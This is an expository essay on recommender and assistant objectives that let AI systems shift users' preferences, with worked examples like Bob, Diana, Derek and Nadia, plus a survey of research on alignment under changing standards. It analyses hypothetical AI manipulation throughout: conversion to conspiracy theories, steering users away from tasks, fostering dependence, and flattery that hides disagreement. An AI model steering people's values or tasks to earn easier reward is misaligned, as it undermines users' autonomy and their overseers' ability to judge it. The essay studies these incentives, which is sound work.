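Before Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he doesn't want to see them even if he later comes to believe them, but once he believes them, he wants to keep seeing them even if he later stops. The best policy is never to show him the theories if his original preferences count, and always to show them if his later preferences count, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

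The real-time objective judges each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, and the initial objective judges every step by the preferences he had at the start:

U_real-time = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

U_initial = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Suppose Bob starts with his original outlook and the system plans H steps ahead. Doing nothing scores a total of 10H under either objective. Under the real-time objective, constant exposure scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Under the initial objective, it scores −100 on every step.

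| Steps planned | Do nothing, either objective | Always expose, real-time | Always expose, initial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

No mixture of the two actions beats the better of these policies. A system optimizing the real-time objective therefore leaves Bob alone if its plan covers one or two steps, and makes him a conspiracy theorist if it covers three or more. A system optimizing the initial objective leaves him alone however many steps its plan covers.

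The initial objective protects Bob only because he did not start as a conspiracy theorist. If developers first learn his preferences after he has become one, every exposure earns a reward of 100 and the system keeps him as he is. If he returned to his original outlook, the system would convert him again. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining may not end it, because Bob would still favour conspiracies in his new ratings, which would make the reward model performatively stable.

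The real-time objective has a different weakness. It adds up scores from different selves as if they were on the same scale. In another example, the original person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer the system to do nothing at every step. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 = 10, but influencing the person and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25. The objective therefore favours influence, against the preference of both selves, because the changed self scores both actions higher.

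A defender of real-time reward might reply that original Bob should have scored the first exposure low enough to outweigh all the later gains. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep countering each other forever.

### Why it is not enough to record the person's preferences

As in performative reinforcement learning, designers could recover an ordinary MDP by expanding the state, here by adding θ. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and the system is considering another exposure. The expanded state includes his new outlook, but the designer still has to choose a single reward for the step. An MDP allows the designer to use either the present Bob's reward of 100, as the real-time objective does, or the original Bob's reward of −100.

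Carroll, Foote and colleagues proved that an ordinary MDP can express any rule for scoring a whole history of states, actions and preferences. The state has to include the history so far, and the agent receives the full score at the end. The best policies are then the same as under the original rule. Since this works for every rule, the conversion gives the designer no reason to prefer one rule over another.

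The reward table may not contain the answer either. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with the original Bob and with the energetic Diana. No rule based only on the mathematical structure can support both choices.

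A designer could separate these two cases by adding more information to the model, such as whether Diana hired the trainer to overcome her reluctance. It is much harder to anticipate every such fact for an assistant that people use in all areas of their lives.

### When serving a wish changes it

The initial objective can still give a system reason to change people, even though its standard stays fixed whatever happens to them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He would never start on his own. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet once he lived as one.

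Under the initial objective, the assistant should turn Derek into a poet and keep him writing, because that is what he most wanted at the start. But once he becomes a poet, he loses that ambition and scores his life at −10 per step. He would have kept the ambition if the assistant had done nothing, so the objective has an influence incentive. The assistant gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences itself, but it can't get the poetry without it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that examples like this can make the later self's dissatisfaction arbitrarily large.

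They consider the assistant's behaviour undesirable, but this is less obvious than in Bob's case. The assistant need not deceive Derek, who cared more about being a poet than about being happy. A designer who favours the unhappy poet's view has to explain why comfort should outrank an ambition that Derek held knowing it might make him unhappy.

### How far ahead the system plans

Under the real-time objective, the system left Bob alone when it planned only one or two steps ahead, which suggests keeping plans short. The horizon, the number of steps over which the system maximizes reward, affects influence in three ways.

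A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence. If it takes 20 conversations to make a user emotionally dependent, a chatbot trained on episodes of five conversations can't carry out the whole process during training.

More steps also give the system more time to make up any reward it loses by influencing the person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues proved a theorem about this for problems with finitely many states, no chance events, two reward functions and a change in the person that the system can't reverse. Suppose each step is judged by the preferences the person has at that step, and some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy earns without it. Then the real-time objective has an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

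The proof works because the system gives up a fixed amount of reward to bring about the change, while the total benefit keeps growing. Suppose a video platform gives up 1,000 units of reward to change a viewer's tastes and gains one extra unit per video afterwards. It makes up the loss after 1,000 videos. An average user of the Chinese short-video platform that ran the bedtime experiment goes through that many in two and a half days.

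A short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader scores an ordinary article at 3 and clickbait at 5. A single clickbait article permanently disillusions the reader, who then scores ordinary articles at 1 and clickbait at 0. A system that optimizes only for the current visit shows clickbait. Over ten visits, showing clickbait first and ordinary articles afterward gives a total score of 5 + 9 = 14, while showing only ordinary articles gives 30.

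The best fixed plan for ten visits has a total of 32. It shows nine ordinary articles and then one piece of clickbait, because nothing after the tenth visit is counted. If the system instead replans at every visit, looking at least two visits ahead, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Changing the planning horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another. A video site that plans further ahead might give up clickbait but start making viewers addicted, because that serves its long-term objective better. Carroll, Foote and colleagues constructed a problem in which influence is the best choice at every odd horizon and never at an even one.

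It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. It chooses one video at a time, but each prediction includes watch time from later recommendations. The company deploys the recommender, records the new sessions and refits the predictions to them. This procedure alternates between estimating the value of a policy and improving the policy, which is a standard way to solve long-horizon problems. If the estimates are accurate enough and users' responses don't drift for other reasons, repeated retraining leads to the policy that maximizes watch time over whole sessions, even though nobody trained the recommender to plan.

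### Eight objectives compared

Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider six objectives besides the real-time and initial ones. In the table, "natural" preferences are those the person would have had if the system had done nothing.

| Objective | Rule | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's preferences at each step judge that step | The person living through a moment judges it | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist |
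| Final | Preferences at the end judge every step | Hindsight is often wiser | Rewards any change that makes the last judge easier to please |
| Initial | Preferences at the start judge every step | Changing the person can't change the standard | Locks people in, or makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural-shifts | Natural preferences at each step judge that step | Allows for people's own development | Still makes Derek a poet, and can't use standards people reach only with the system's help |
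| Constrained real-time | Real-time, but the system must leave the natural evolution of preferences unchanged | Rules out influence altogether | Forbids welcome changes too, and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Present preferences judge the next step alone | The system can't plan a long campaign | Shows clickbait, and loses the benefits of planning |
| Privileged | One chosen set of preferences judges every step | Works if the choice is right | Somebody has to make the choice |
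| ParetoUD | The system may act only if every possible self finds the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves no self worse off than inaction would | Often allows only inaction |

The final objective gives the strongest incentive to influence Bob. Even with a single step, Bob afterwards scores that step at 100 if the system exposed him to conspiracies, but at 10 if it left him alone. The natural-shifts objective is similar to path-specific objectives and to the natural-preference term in penalties on preference shifts.

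Developers may adopt one of these objectives without meaning to. A recommender trained to collect clicks over time roughly follows the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step, because the rater judges the whole answer after being influenced by it. If each answer counts as a step, the training resembles the myopic objective.

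Training a chatbot over long conversations against a reward model fitted beforehand is closer to the initial objective. If a therapy patient endorses unhealthy thought patterns when developers collect his preferences, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have begun to question them.

Suppose a designer wants the system to leave Bob alone, spare Derek the poetry and avoid clickbait. Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD guarantee all three results, and they do so by always choosing the default action. The privileged objective can also produce them, but only if the designer lets the original Bob, the unhappy poet and the disillusioned reader judge. Because the original Bob is an earlier self and the other two are later selves, the designer can't get all three results by always trusting the earlier self or always trusting the later one.

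All these comparisons assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action would change the person. Real developers would have to estimate both. Better estimates would make the consequences of each objective clearer, but the selves would still disagree.

### Changes that every self accepts

Some influence is the whole point of a system, as with a tutor or a therapist. ParetoUD is an attempt to allow it without deciding which self is right. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that policy π is expected to earn when θ judges every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if

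EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could come to have.

ParetoUD then picks a policy that passes this test and is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. The rule never adds different selves' scores together, so the scores don't need a common scale.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An assistant could persuade Taylor to take either path. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but Taylor's present self and both future selves agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the assistant encourage either career, but doesn't help it choose between them.

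In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. Over ten steps, original Bob scores inaction at 100. A single exposure would lower that total to 90 − 100 = −10, so he vetoes it. The conspiracy theorist scores ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but he can't veto it because inaction is the baseline. The numbers are the same in Diana's case, so the rule forbids her trainer from ever nudging her.

The result in the clickbait example also depends on the baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues treat ordinary articles as the default, which they concede is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose instead that the site shows clickbait by default. With the scores used earlier, switching to ordinary articles would lower the trusting reader's score from 5 to 3 per visit, so that self would veto the switch, and ParetoUD would require the site to keep showing clickbait. Researchers who study how social media amplifies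 content disagree about the right baseline, and have used chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all.

The rule can also become stricter as a system becomes more capable, because every self the system could produce gets a veto, even if the system would never produce it. If Taylor's assistant could also turn Taylor into a recluse who hated all work, the recluse's objection would block both careers. To avoid that, somebody would have to decide which possible selves deserve a veto, and ParetoUD was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

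If nothing passes the test, Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that designers reconsider whether to build the system. That is sensible for a system that can only expose Bob to conspiracy theories, but a personal trainer would fail the test for the same formal reason, and many people would pay for one.

### Choosing for a changing self

Philosophers have considered this problem in decisions people make about their own lives. Parfit observed in 1982 that someone might want to evaluate a whole life without favouring any moment in it, but that every evaluation is made at a particular time. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change people in ways they can't assess in advance, which leaves them no rational basis for choosing those experiences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites Paul's work as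 a reason not to anchor people to their current values, because that could keep them from having such experiences.

Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he argues that people should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. A simple version with fixed weights shows what this would mean for Bob. Let w be the weight on original Bob and 1 − w the weight on the conspiracy theorist. Each step of doing nothing is then worth

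10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100,

and each exposure is worth

−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w.

Doing nothing is better if w is above 200/310, or about 65 percent. With equal weights, the system should make Bob a conspiracy theorist. Because Diana's numbers are the same, the trainer should nudge her only if tired Diana's weight is below 65 percent. A designer can get the intuitive answer in both cases by using different weights, but then which influence is acceptable depends entirely on the choice of weights.

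Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant step forward, but they are unsure how anyone would set the weights for a long series of decisions. A person who reassesses the weights at every decision can end up with inconsistent plans, even if the weights are reasonable. It is also unclear whether weights and preferences are separate, since original Bob's score of −100 may already include his opinion of the person he would become.

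A closely related debate concerns nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing the preferences people judge by, as Bob's case shows. He proposed that a nudge should be good for people by their own judgement both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to policies with many steps, and also requires the agreement of possible selves that the person never becomes.

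### Judging how preferences change

Many people would say that Bob and Diana differ in how they change, because conspiracy theories mislead people and a bit of encouragement to exercise doesn't. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use the term "preference-change preferences" for what people want from the process that forms their preferences, such as learning rather than manipulation. Someone with preferences of this kind could object to a change even if every later self were pleased with the result.

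A DR-MDP cannot directly record such an objection, because its reward functions score states and actions but not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest adding scores for those changes. Original Bob could then accept becoming more sceptical of official sources through argument but reject the same change through selective videos. The conspiracy theorist might score the videos as fair education, though, so the designer would again have to choose whose scores to use.

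It can be hard to tell why people's judgements changed, even when no AI has tried to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes people whose moral judgements changed over several sessions, including two groups who relied on fewer features of each scenario as time went on. Their answers alone don't show whether these groups had worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later judgements, or had stopped considering all the information, in which case their earlier judgements are a better guide.

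In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that developers govern how preferences develop over time instead of picking one set to satisfy. They want that development to be coherent, supported by the person's own reflection, based on good information, protected from manipulation and empowering when the future is uncertain. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Alice's case fits this division well, since the burger satisfies a momentary want and her original instruction served a longer-term goal.

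However, giving priority to deeper layers doesn't always lead to the better choice. Derek's wish to be a poet belongs to his identity, so this rule would favour the life he comes to hate. A developer also can't measure the layers without affecting them, since asking people what they want can shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that choosing an option can make people value it more.

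### Assistants that hold people back

Tomašev and colleagues modelled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. They represent a person's values as a point V, the assistant's model of those values as M, and the values that work best in current conditions as E. After each step, the assistant moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V. V moves a fraction w of the way towards E as the person learns from experience, and a fraction α of the way towards M under the assistant's influence. The full model also includes influence from friends and random exploration.

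Leaving those two out, suppose conditions change steadily, so that E moves a distance v per step. The person and the assistant eventually follow at the same speed, each some distance behind. For M to move v per step, it must trail V by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the person back by αv/λ per step. For the person still to advance by v, learning has to contribute v + αv/λ, so the person trails E by

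(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, someone without an assistant trails by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 increases the gap to 0.5 if it updates slowly (λ = 0.05), but only to 0.2 if it updates faster (λ = 0.2). In the full model, too, assistants that don't adapt can lock individuals and groups into outdated values. The model assumes that people rely on an assistant whose values resemble their own, even when both have fallen behind, so they may not notice.

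This is a good argument for updating an assistant's picture of its user, but it depends on two assumptions that the DR-MDP examples call into question. The first is that some values suit current conditions best, whereas Bob's two selves disagree about what is best. The second is that assistants only pull people back towards their earlier values, but a system that followed the real-time objective would update quickly and still gain by moving people towards values that are easier to satisfy.

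### Standards that belong to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests judging the system by norms suited to its task and role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, instead of by any one person's preferences. A good personal trainer pushes a tired client who signed up for training, and a good librarian doesn't try to convert readers to a conspiracy theory. Such norms can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, even though their reward tables are identical, because they take into account what the system is for.

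The designer must still keep the system from raising its score by changing which task it is given. Suppose an assistant earns 9 points for telling a joke and 4 for helping with a tax return. If it maximizes total points, it has a reason to talk its user out of doing taxes, even if it does every task as asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive.

Their remedy is to give the assistant incomplete preferences, so that it compares two courses of events only if the user makes the same requests at the same times in both. It would prefer a correct tax return to a wrong one, but would have no preference between an evening of taxes and an evening of jokes, and so no consistent reason to steer the user towards either. A designer could try treating the user's preferences the same way, so that the assistant served whichever preferences the user had without favouring any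 of them. Nobody yet knows how to build incomplete preferences into large systems. They also wouldn't prevent influence that happens as a side effect. An assistant that isn't trying to change Alice's diet might still change it by how it answers her questions about food.

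## Does "aligned" still have a definite meaning when deployment changes the standard?

An AI system is called aligned if its behaviour meets some standard, usually the intentions or values of the people it serves. If using the system changes those intentions or values, the same behaviour can meet the standard at release and fail it a year later. Behaviour that fails at first can also pass later because users have come to like it. A critic could conclude that "aligned" doesn't describe the system at all, since whether the word applies depends on when people judge the system and how it has changed them.

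*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for the problem that deploying an AI system can change the standard for judging whether it is aligned. The term extends performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict, to changes in the standard itself. For example, widespread use of AI might make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own.

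Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that deployment may also change what the words in a standard mean. Suppose developers train an assistant to get a user's consent, meaning explicit approval, before it does anything important. As the assistant becomes part of people's lives and builds rapport with them, they start approving things they would once have refused. It still gets explicit approval every time, but the approval no longer shows that the user decided freely. Spizzirri calls the general difficulty the extended frame problem: any fixed encoding of values will fit badly in situations the system itself brings about. Retraining on new ratings may not help, because the raters still use the old concepts.

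A harder case is an assistant that slowly makes people content to leave decisions to it, since many objectives target contentment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such delegation in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send Claude's words unchanged. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations where this risk was moderate or severe. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether Claude had made anyone more willing to delegate. They also point out that deferring to somebody isn't harmful in itself.

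Suppose, with invented scores, that a woman called Nadia can have either of two assistants. The deciding assistant makes choices for her, from replies to friends to which jobs she applies for. The advising assistant sets out the options and leaves the choice to her. After a year with either one, she prefers its way of working:

| Who judges | The assistant decides | Nadia decides with advice |
|---|---|---|
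| Nadia at the start | 3 | 7 |
| Nadia after a year with the deciding assistant | 9 | 4 |
| Nadia after a year with the advising assistant | 2 | 9 |

The deciding assistant fails by the standard Nadia starts with and passes by the one it leaves her with.

### Incoherent, open or impossible to check

The critic might mean that the idea of alignment contradicts itself or, less strongly, that it makes sense but doesn't settle which standard applies. Or the critic might accept a particular standard but object that nobody can check before release whether a system meets it.

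The scores in the table are consistent because they measure alignment with different standards. Let A(π, s) be how well a system π meets a standard s, s₀ the standard before deployment, and s_π the standard people hold after living with π. For the deciding assistant, A(π, s₀) is 3 and A(π, s_π) is 9. "Accurate" is ambiguous in the same way as "aligned" when a bank's model changes who defaults, and the theory of performative prediction removed that ambiguity by specifying which data each loss refers to.

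If an aligned system is defined as one that the people it shapes approve of, there may be no aligned choice. Suppose people who live with an assistant come to want independence, and people who live without one come to want help. Then neither deploying the assistant nor withholding it satisfies the people who live with the result, much as no single forecast came true for the pupils who got help only below a cutoff. Each individual judgement is still definite.

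Großmann's argument that alignment is not well defined mostly supports the weaker claim that it is underspecified. Somebody has to choose a standard, find out what people want and what effects actions will have, and decide what to do when the standard changes. Performative target shift makes the choice of standard unavoidable, because the word "aligned" doesn't specify which row of the table applies.

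Spizzirri's example also leaves open whether "consent" means explicit approval or approval free of manipulation, and an assistant can pass one test and fail the other. Courts have long been able to set aside a will or contract that a trusted carer or adviser obtained through undue influence. Spizzirri therefore overstates the novelty of consent manipulated through an artificial relationship by calling it a new ethical category that did not exist when the developers encoded the value. Developers who treated a click as consent could have known better. Some changes will be unforeseeable, but this example doesn't show that every fixed encoding must fail. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed approach nobody has thought of yet might work.

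The objection that nobody can check alignment in advance is strongest when the standard is about consequences. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. A new pathogen later turns out to rely on a similar binding process, so the same help could now be used to make the pathogen more dangerous. No test before release could have accounted for a pathogen that did not yet exist. Developers can still check narrower promises, such as that an assistant always shows the user a message before sending it.

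The term "aligned" is therefore incomplete until somebody names a standard, and nobody can guarantee good consequences in an open world, but it doesn't follow that the concept is incoherent.

### Fixing the standard before deployment

Großmann wants evaluators to set the standard in advance, because otherwise they can afterwards describe almost any bad result as unintended. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If language models later did serious harm, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a standard based on eventual consequences, even though it did what people wanted and nobody could have foreseen the harm. Negligence law, by contrast, judges people by what they could have known when they acted.

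If the standard is fixed in advance, the deciding assistant scores 3 and the advising assistant scores 7, whatever Nadia later comes to think. The verdict is definite, and the deciding assistant can't improve its score by changing her.

The drawback is that people may be right to change their minds. Tomašev and colleagues, whose model showed how assistants can hold users back, extend it to institutions that adapt to what people value. Let v be the speed at which outside events alone would change social conditions, and κ how quickly institutions follow people's values. As before, w is how quickly people learn from experience, α is the assistant's influence and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user. Social conditions then change at the speed

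v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)].

With κ = w = 0.1, society moves at half of v if assistants have no influence. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, it moves at a sixth of v, because people's outdated values hold back their institutions as well. If assistants never update, the speed falls towards zero.

But how much a fixed standard locks in depends on what it covers. Requiring the assistant to serve Nadia's tastes as they were in January would make it harder for her to change, whereas requiring it to ask before acting leaves her free to change her mind about nearly everything else. The second rule is also easier to test, but passing that test is little evidence that she will end up with a good life.

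Choosing when to fix the standard is also a problem. If developers fix it for each new version just before release, most of the people they ask may have spent years with the previous version.

### Judging a system by the world it would produce

One alternative is to count the changes a system causes as part of its results. De Unánue and Sobrino propose this in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) for models that governments and other institutions use. Under their criterion, performative validity, a model is good if deploying it has the desired effects compared with what the institution does now. For example, software that flags police officers at risk of harmful incidents is meant to change how officers and their supervisors behave, so an evaluation that held their behaviour fixed would leave out the effect the software is meant to have.

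In Nadia's case, an evaluator would compare a year with each assistant and a year with neither. This is more informative than testing the assistants on Nadia as she was in January, but the evaluator still needs a way to score each year. The deciding assistant may score higher if the measure is missed appointments, while the advising assistant scores higher if the measure is how many decisions Nadia made herself.

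De Unánue and Sobrino accept that deciding whose desired effects count is a political question, and they leave it to the system's stakeholders. This is reasonable when a court service decides how many people to hold before trial. It works less well when the system changes what the stakeholders want. If Nadia scores her year after each assistant has changed what she wants, both assistants get 9, so we can't use her scores to choose between them.

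### Why approval afterwards is not enough

Philosophers have studied the same pattern in choices parents make for their children. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) discusses a mother deciding whether her deaf baby, Stevie, should have cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the hearing nerve. The mother predicts that if she declines the implants, she will love the person Stevie becomes and be glad of her choice, so she concludes that she should decline them.

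Howard (2015) replies in *Transforming Others* that a mother who chose the implants could predict the same gladness and reach the opposite conclusion. Howard claims only that this reasoning can't justify either choice, not that either choice is wrong. Predicting that Stevie himself would be glad doesn't solve the problem. An old French circus clown once blessed his father on television for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown's gratitude seems sincere, but few people would think it justified what his father did.

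Expecting to be glad of a choice is sometimes a good guide. Howard recounts Harman's example of staying in to finish a paper because she will be glad of it tomorrow. She has a deadline, so her gladness would reflect a reason she has anyway. The clown's gratitude, however, depends on values he acquired because of what his father did.

The same distinction applies when a developer surveys users. Suppose nine out of ten people approve of whichever assistant they have used for a year. A 90 percent approval rate for the deciding assistant is then no evidence that it is better than the advising assistant, which would have got the same rate. Requiring a system to satisfy the people it has changed is therefore too weak, just as requiring a hospital's model to be stable is too weak, because a stable model can still lead to more deaths.

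Howard's remedy is to consider people's attitudes in all the relevant futures. If 30 percent of people regretted using the deciding assistant and only 5 percent regretted using the advising one, a developer would have some reason to prefer the advising one. Sharma and colleagues did find such regret among users who had sent messages that Claude drafted and later felt that the messages were not really their own. But a developer can't choose between Nadia's two assistants by comparing futures, because she is satisfied in both.

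### Asking people whom the system did not shape

A standard can rule out self-approval by requiring that someone the system has not influenced also endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran include reflective endorsement among their constraints on how preferences develop, but they judge it by the preferences a person has at the end, so the deciding assistant would pass. It would also meet their condition that factual errors which shape a person's preferences must not grow, because Nadia need not believe anything false about her life.

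Developers could instead describe both years accurately to Nadia beforehand, or to similar people who have never used the assistant. If these judges score the options 3 and 7, as she did at the start, the deciding assistant fails even if its users are content. The test requires only that this assistant did not produce the judges' values, not that those values are free of all influence, which would be impossible to show.

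Independent judges may know too little about living with the assistant. Nine out of ten deaf children have hearing parents, and Howard notes that these parents may struggle to imagine the child's future point of view. Similarly, people who have never delegated a decision may overestimate how much they would miss making it. They would learn what delegating is like from a year with the assistant, but that year would also influence the standard they judge by. Independent judges also become harder to find as assistants spread.

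This requirement works better as a veto than as a complete standard. It prevents a developer from claiming success based on approval that the system itself created. But it can also rule out a change that only people who have gone through it can appreciate, such as, some might say, learning to enjoy difficult music.

The evaluator could also ask whether Nadia's choices still express her own values. Sharma and colleagues treat an interaction as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less consistent with their values. By values they mean deep principles, not passing preferences, so delegation can pass the test. Somebody who navigates by satellite has lost the skill of steering by the stars but still chooses where to go. The test separates harmless from harmful delegation as long as the assistant doesn't change those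 deep principles. If it does, the evaluator again has to decide whether the old or the new ones count.

### Treating alignment as continuing revision

Großmann, Kanwal and Tran, and Tomašev and colleagues all conclude that developers can't settle alignment once before release. Spizzirri argues that ordinary retraining isn't enough either. Developers who retrain every month replace one fixed target with another, which the system pursues until the next update. Spizzirri calls this periodic re-closure and proposes an "open" specification instead. It would let the system revise its objective, and the concepts in that objective, through constant contact with people's moral discussions. Nobody has built such a system. Spizzirri considers fixed specifications adequate for limited tools under outside supervision and intends the proposal for autonomous systems.

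Revising the standard to match Nadia's current views can incorporate changes she made for good reasons, but also changes the assistant caused. Suppose people at first delegate 10 percent of their decisions, and will always accept an assistant that takes on up to 10 percentage points more than they are used to. Each year's version takes on 5 points more than the last, and users approve it. After ten versions, people delegate 60 percent of their decisions, although at the start they would have rejected anything above 20 percent.

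Kanwal and Tran's condition of bounded influence could stop this drift. It limits how far a system may move people's expected preferences from where a baseline policy would have left them, both at each step and in total. In a simplified version that limits the gap to 20 percentage points, whether a system passes depends on the baseline. Every release passes when compared with the previous year's version, because it adds only five points, but the fifth version fails when compared with people who have no assistant and still delegate 10 percent, because the gap has reached 25 points. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and might be a human tutor in education. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination.

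Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening an assistant's influence when the user's values are far from those that suit current conditions. In a simulation, this let users adapt after a sudden change, provided that the assistant also updated its picture of the users quickly. The simulation represents the most suitable values as a known point, but there is no such measurement for how many decisions Nadia ought to make herself.

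Her continued use of the assistant is no substitute for it. In the model, the probability that a person uses the assistant is exp(−5g²), where g is the gap between the person's values and the assistant's picture of them. Take the earlier example, in which suitable values move 0.01 per step, w = 0.1 and λ = 0.05. The gap g is then 0.2, so people use the assistant 82 percent of the time. But their distance from suitable values depends on the assistant's influence:

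| Influence of the assistant (α) | Use of the assistant | User's distance from suitable values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 82% | 0.9 |

Tomašev and colleagues call this combination of steady use and growing distance a "trust trap". Flattery makes the trap harder to escape by hiding the remaining disagreement between user and assistant.

Spizzirri acknowledges that an open system's values might diverge from human ones, or that someone might manipulate their development. The proposed safeguard is to observe the system, much as psychologists follow children's moral development and notice when it goes wrong. The comparison is weak because the people who supervise an assistant may also use it, and so may get some of their standards from it, while psychologists don't usually get theirs from the children they study.

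If the standard will keep being revised, there must therefore be rules about who may change it and what evidence they may use. This moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process, as Großmann says of proposals to align AI with the results of such a process. That is still progress if the system influences the process less than it influences its users' preferences. Requiring people outside the user base to approve any increase in delegation would have stopped the yearly drift, if their own views had stayed the same.

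### What a test can establish

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write a deployed system's behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C).

M is the model. S is everything built around it, such as instructions, memory, tools and the user interface. C is the context, including the users, the task and the supervisors. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One clinic shows users the model's initial answer, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's allergies and current medicines before recommending anything. A test of the model alone gives both clinics the same score, although the system that asks first is safer.

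An experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues shows that developers can't correct for this with a standard adjustment. They tested three models under four sets of instructions and collected 180 transcripts. Two coders scored how well each answer helped users check it, from 0 to 2. Instructions designed to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under every set. The effect of the instructions therefore depends on the model, and someone has to test the two together.

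Testing the combination at launch still isn't enough if the system changes C. Suppose the deciding assistant gets one decision in 100 wrong. At first Nadia checks its work and catches 80 percent of the mistakes, so two in every 1,000 decisions go wrong unnoticed. After a year she trusts it and catches only 10 percent, so nine in every 1,000 do. The model, the software around it and even the standard are the same as before. A developer could have anticipated this only by testing the assistant with people who had already used it for a long time.

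Existing benchmarks would miss the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 of them and found that none scored whether a model helps users verify its answers, and only one gave even partial weight to users' control over how the model works. They took their eight criteria from studies of how people interact with computers, and they accept that other criteria would reveal other gaps. Their criteria also omit whether an interaction changes what the user wants.

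Testing one assistant at a time also misses the effects of mass use, just as a small trial of the app did not reveal that it would clog a back road. In Großmann's example, AI makes public comments and official applications so easy to write that they could overwhelm the offices that read them, even if each assistant does exactly what its user asked. Großmann concludes that alignment does not compose, meaning that systems that are each aligned may still have unacceptable effects together.

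Companies measure their products in use through clicks, completed tasks and how many customers stay. Vishwarupe and colleagues object that these figures measure whether a system serves the company's goals, not necessarily the user's. Approval ratings have a further weakness, because people may like an assistant more as they check it less.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replacing a single alignment score with a profile that includes evidence about the model, its interactions with users and the effect of different software around it, and lists the deployments that evidence covers. For a system that may change its users, the profile would also need to include who set the standard, when, and whether they had already used the system. A developer could then make a definite claim. For example, adults who had never used an assistant might set a standard in January, and the developer might claim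 that the assistant, with a given interface, met that standard throughout a year of use by similar adults. Others could check whether that claim was true, but it would not cover a second year.
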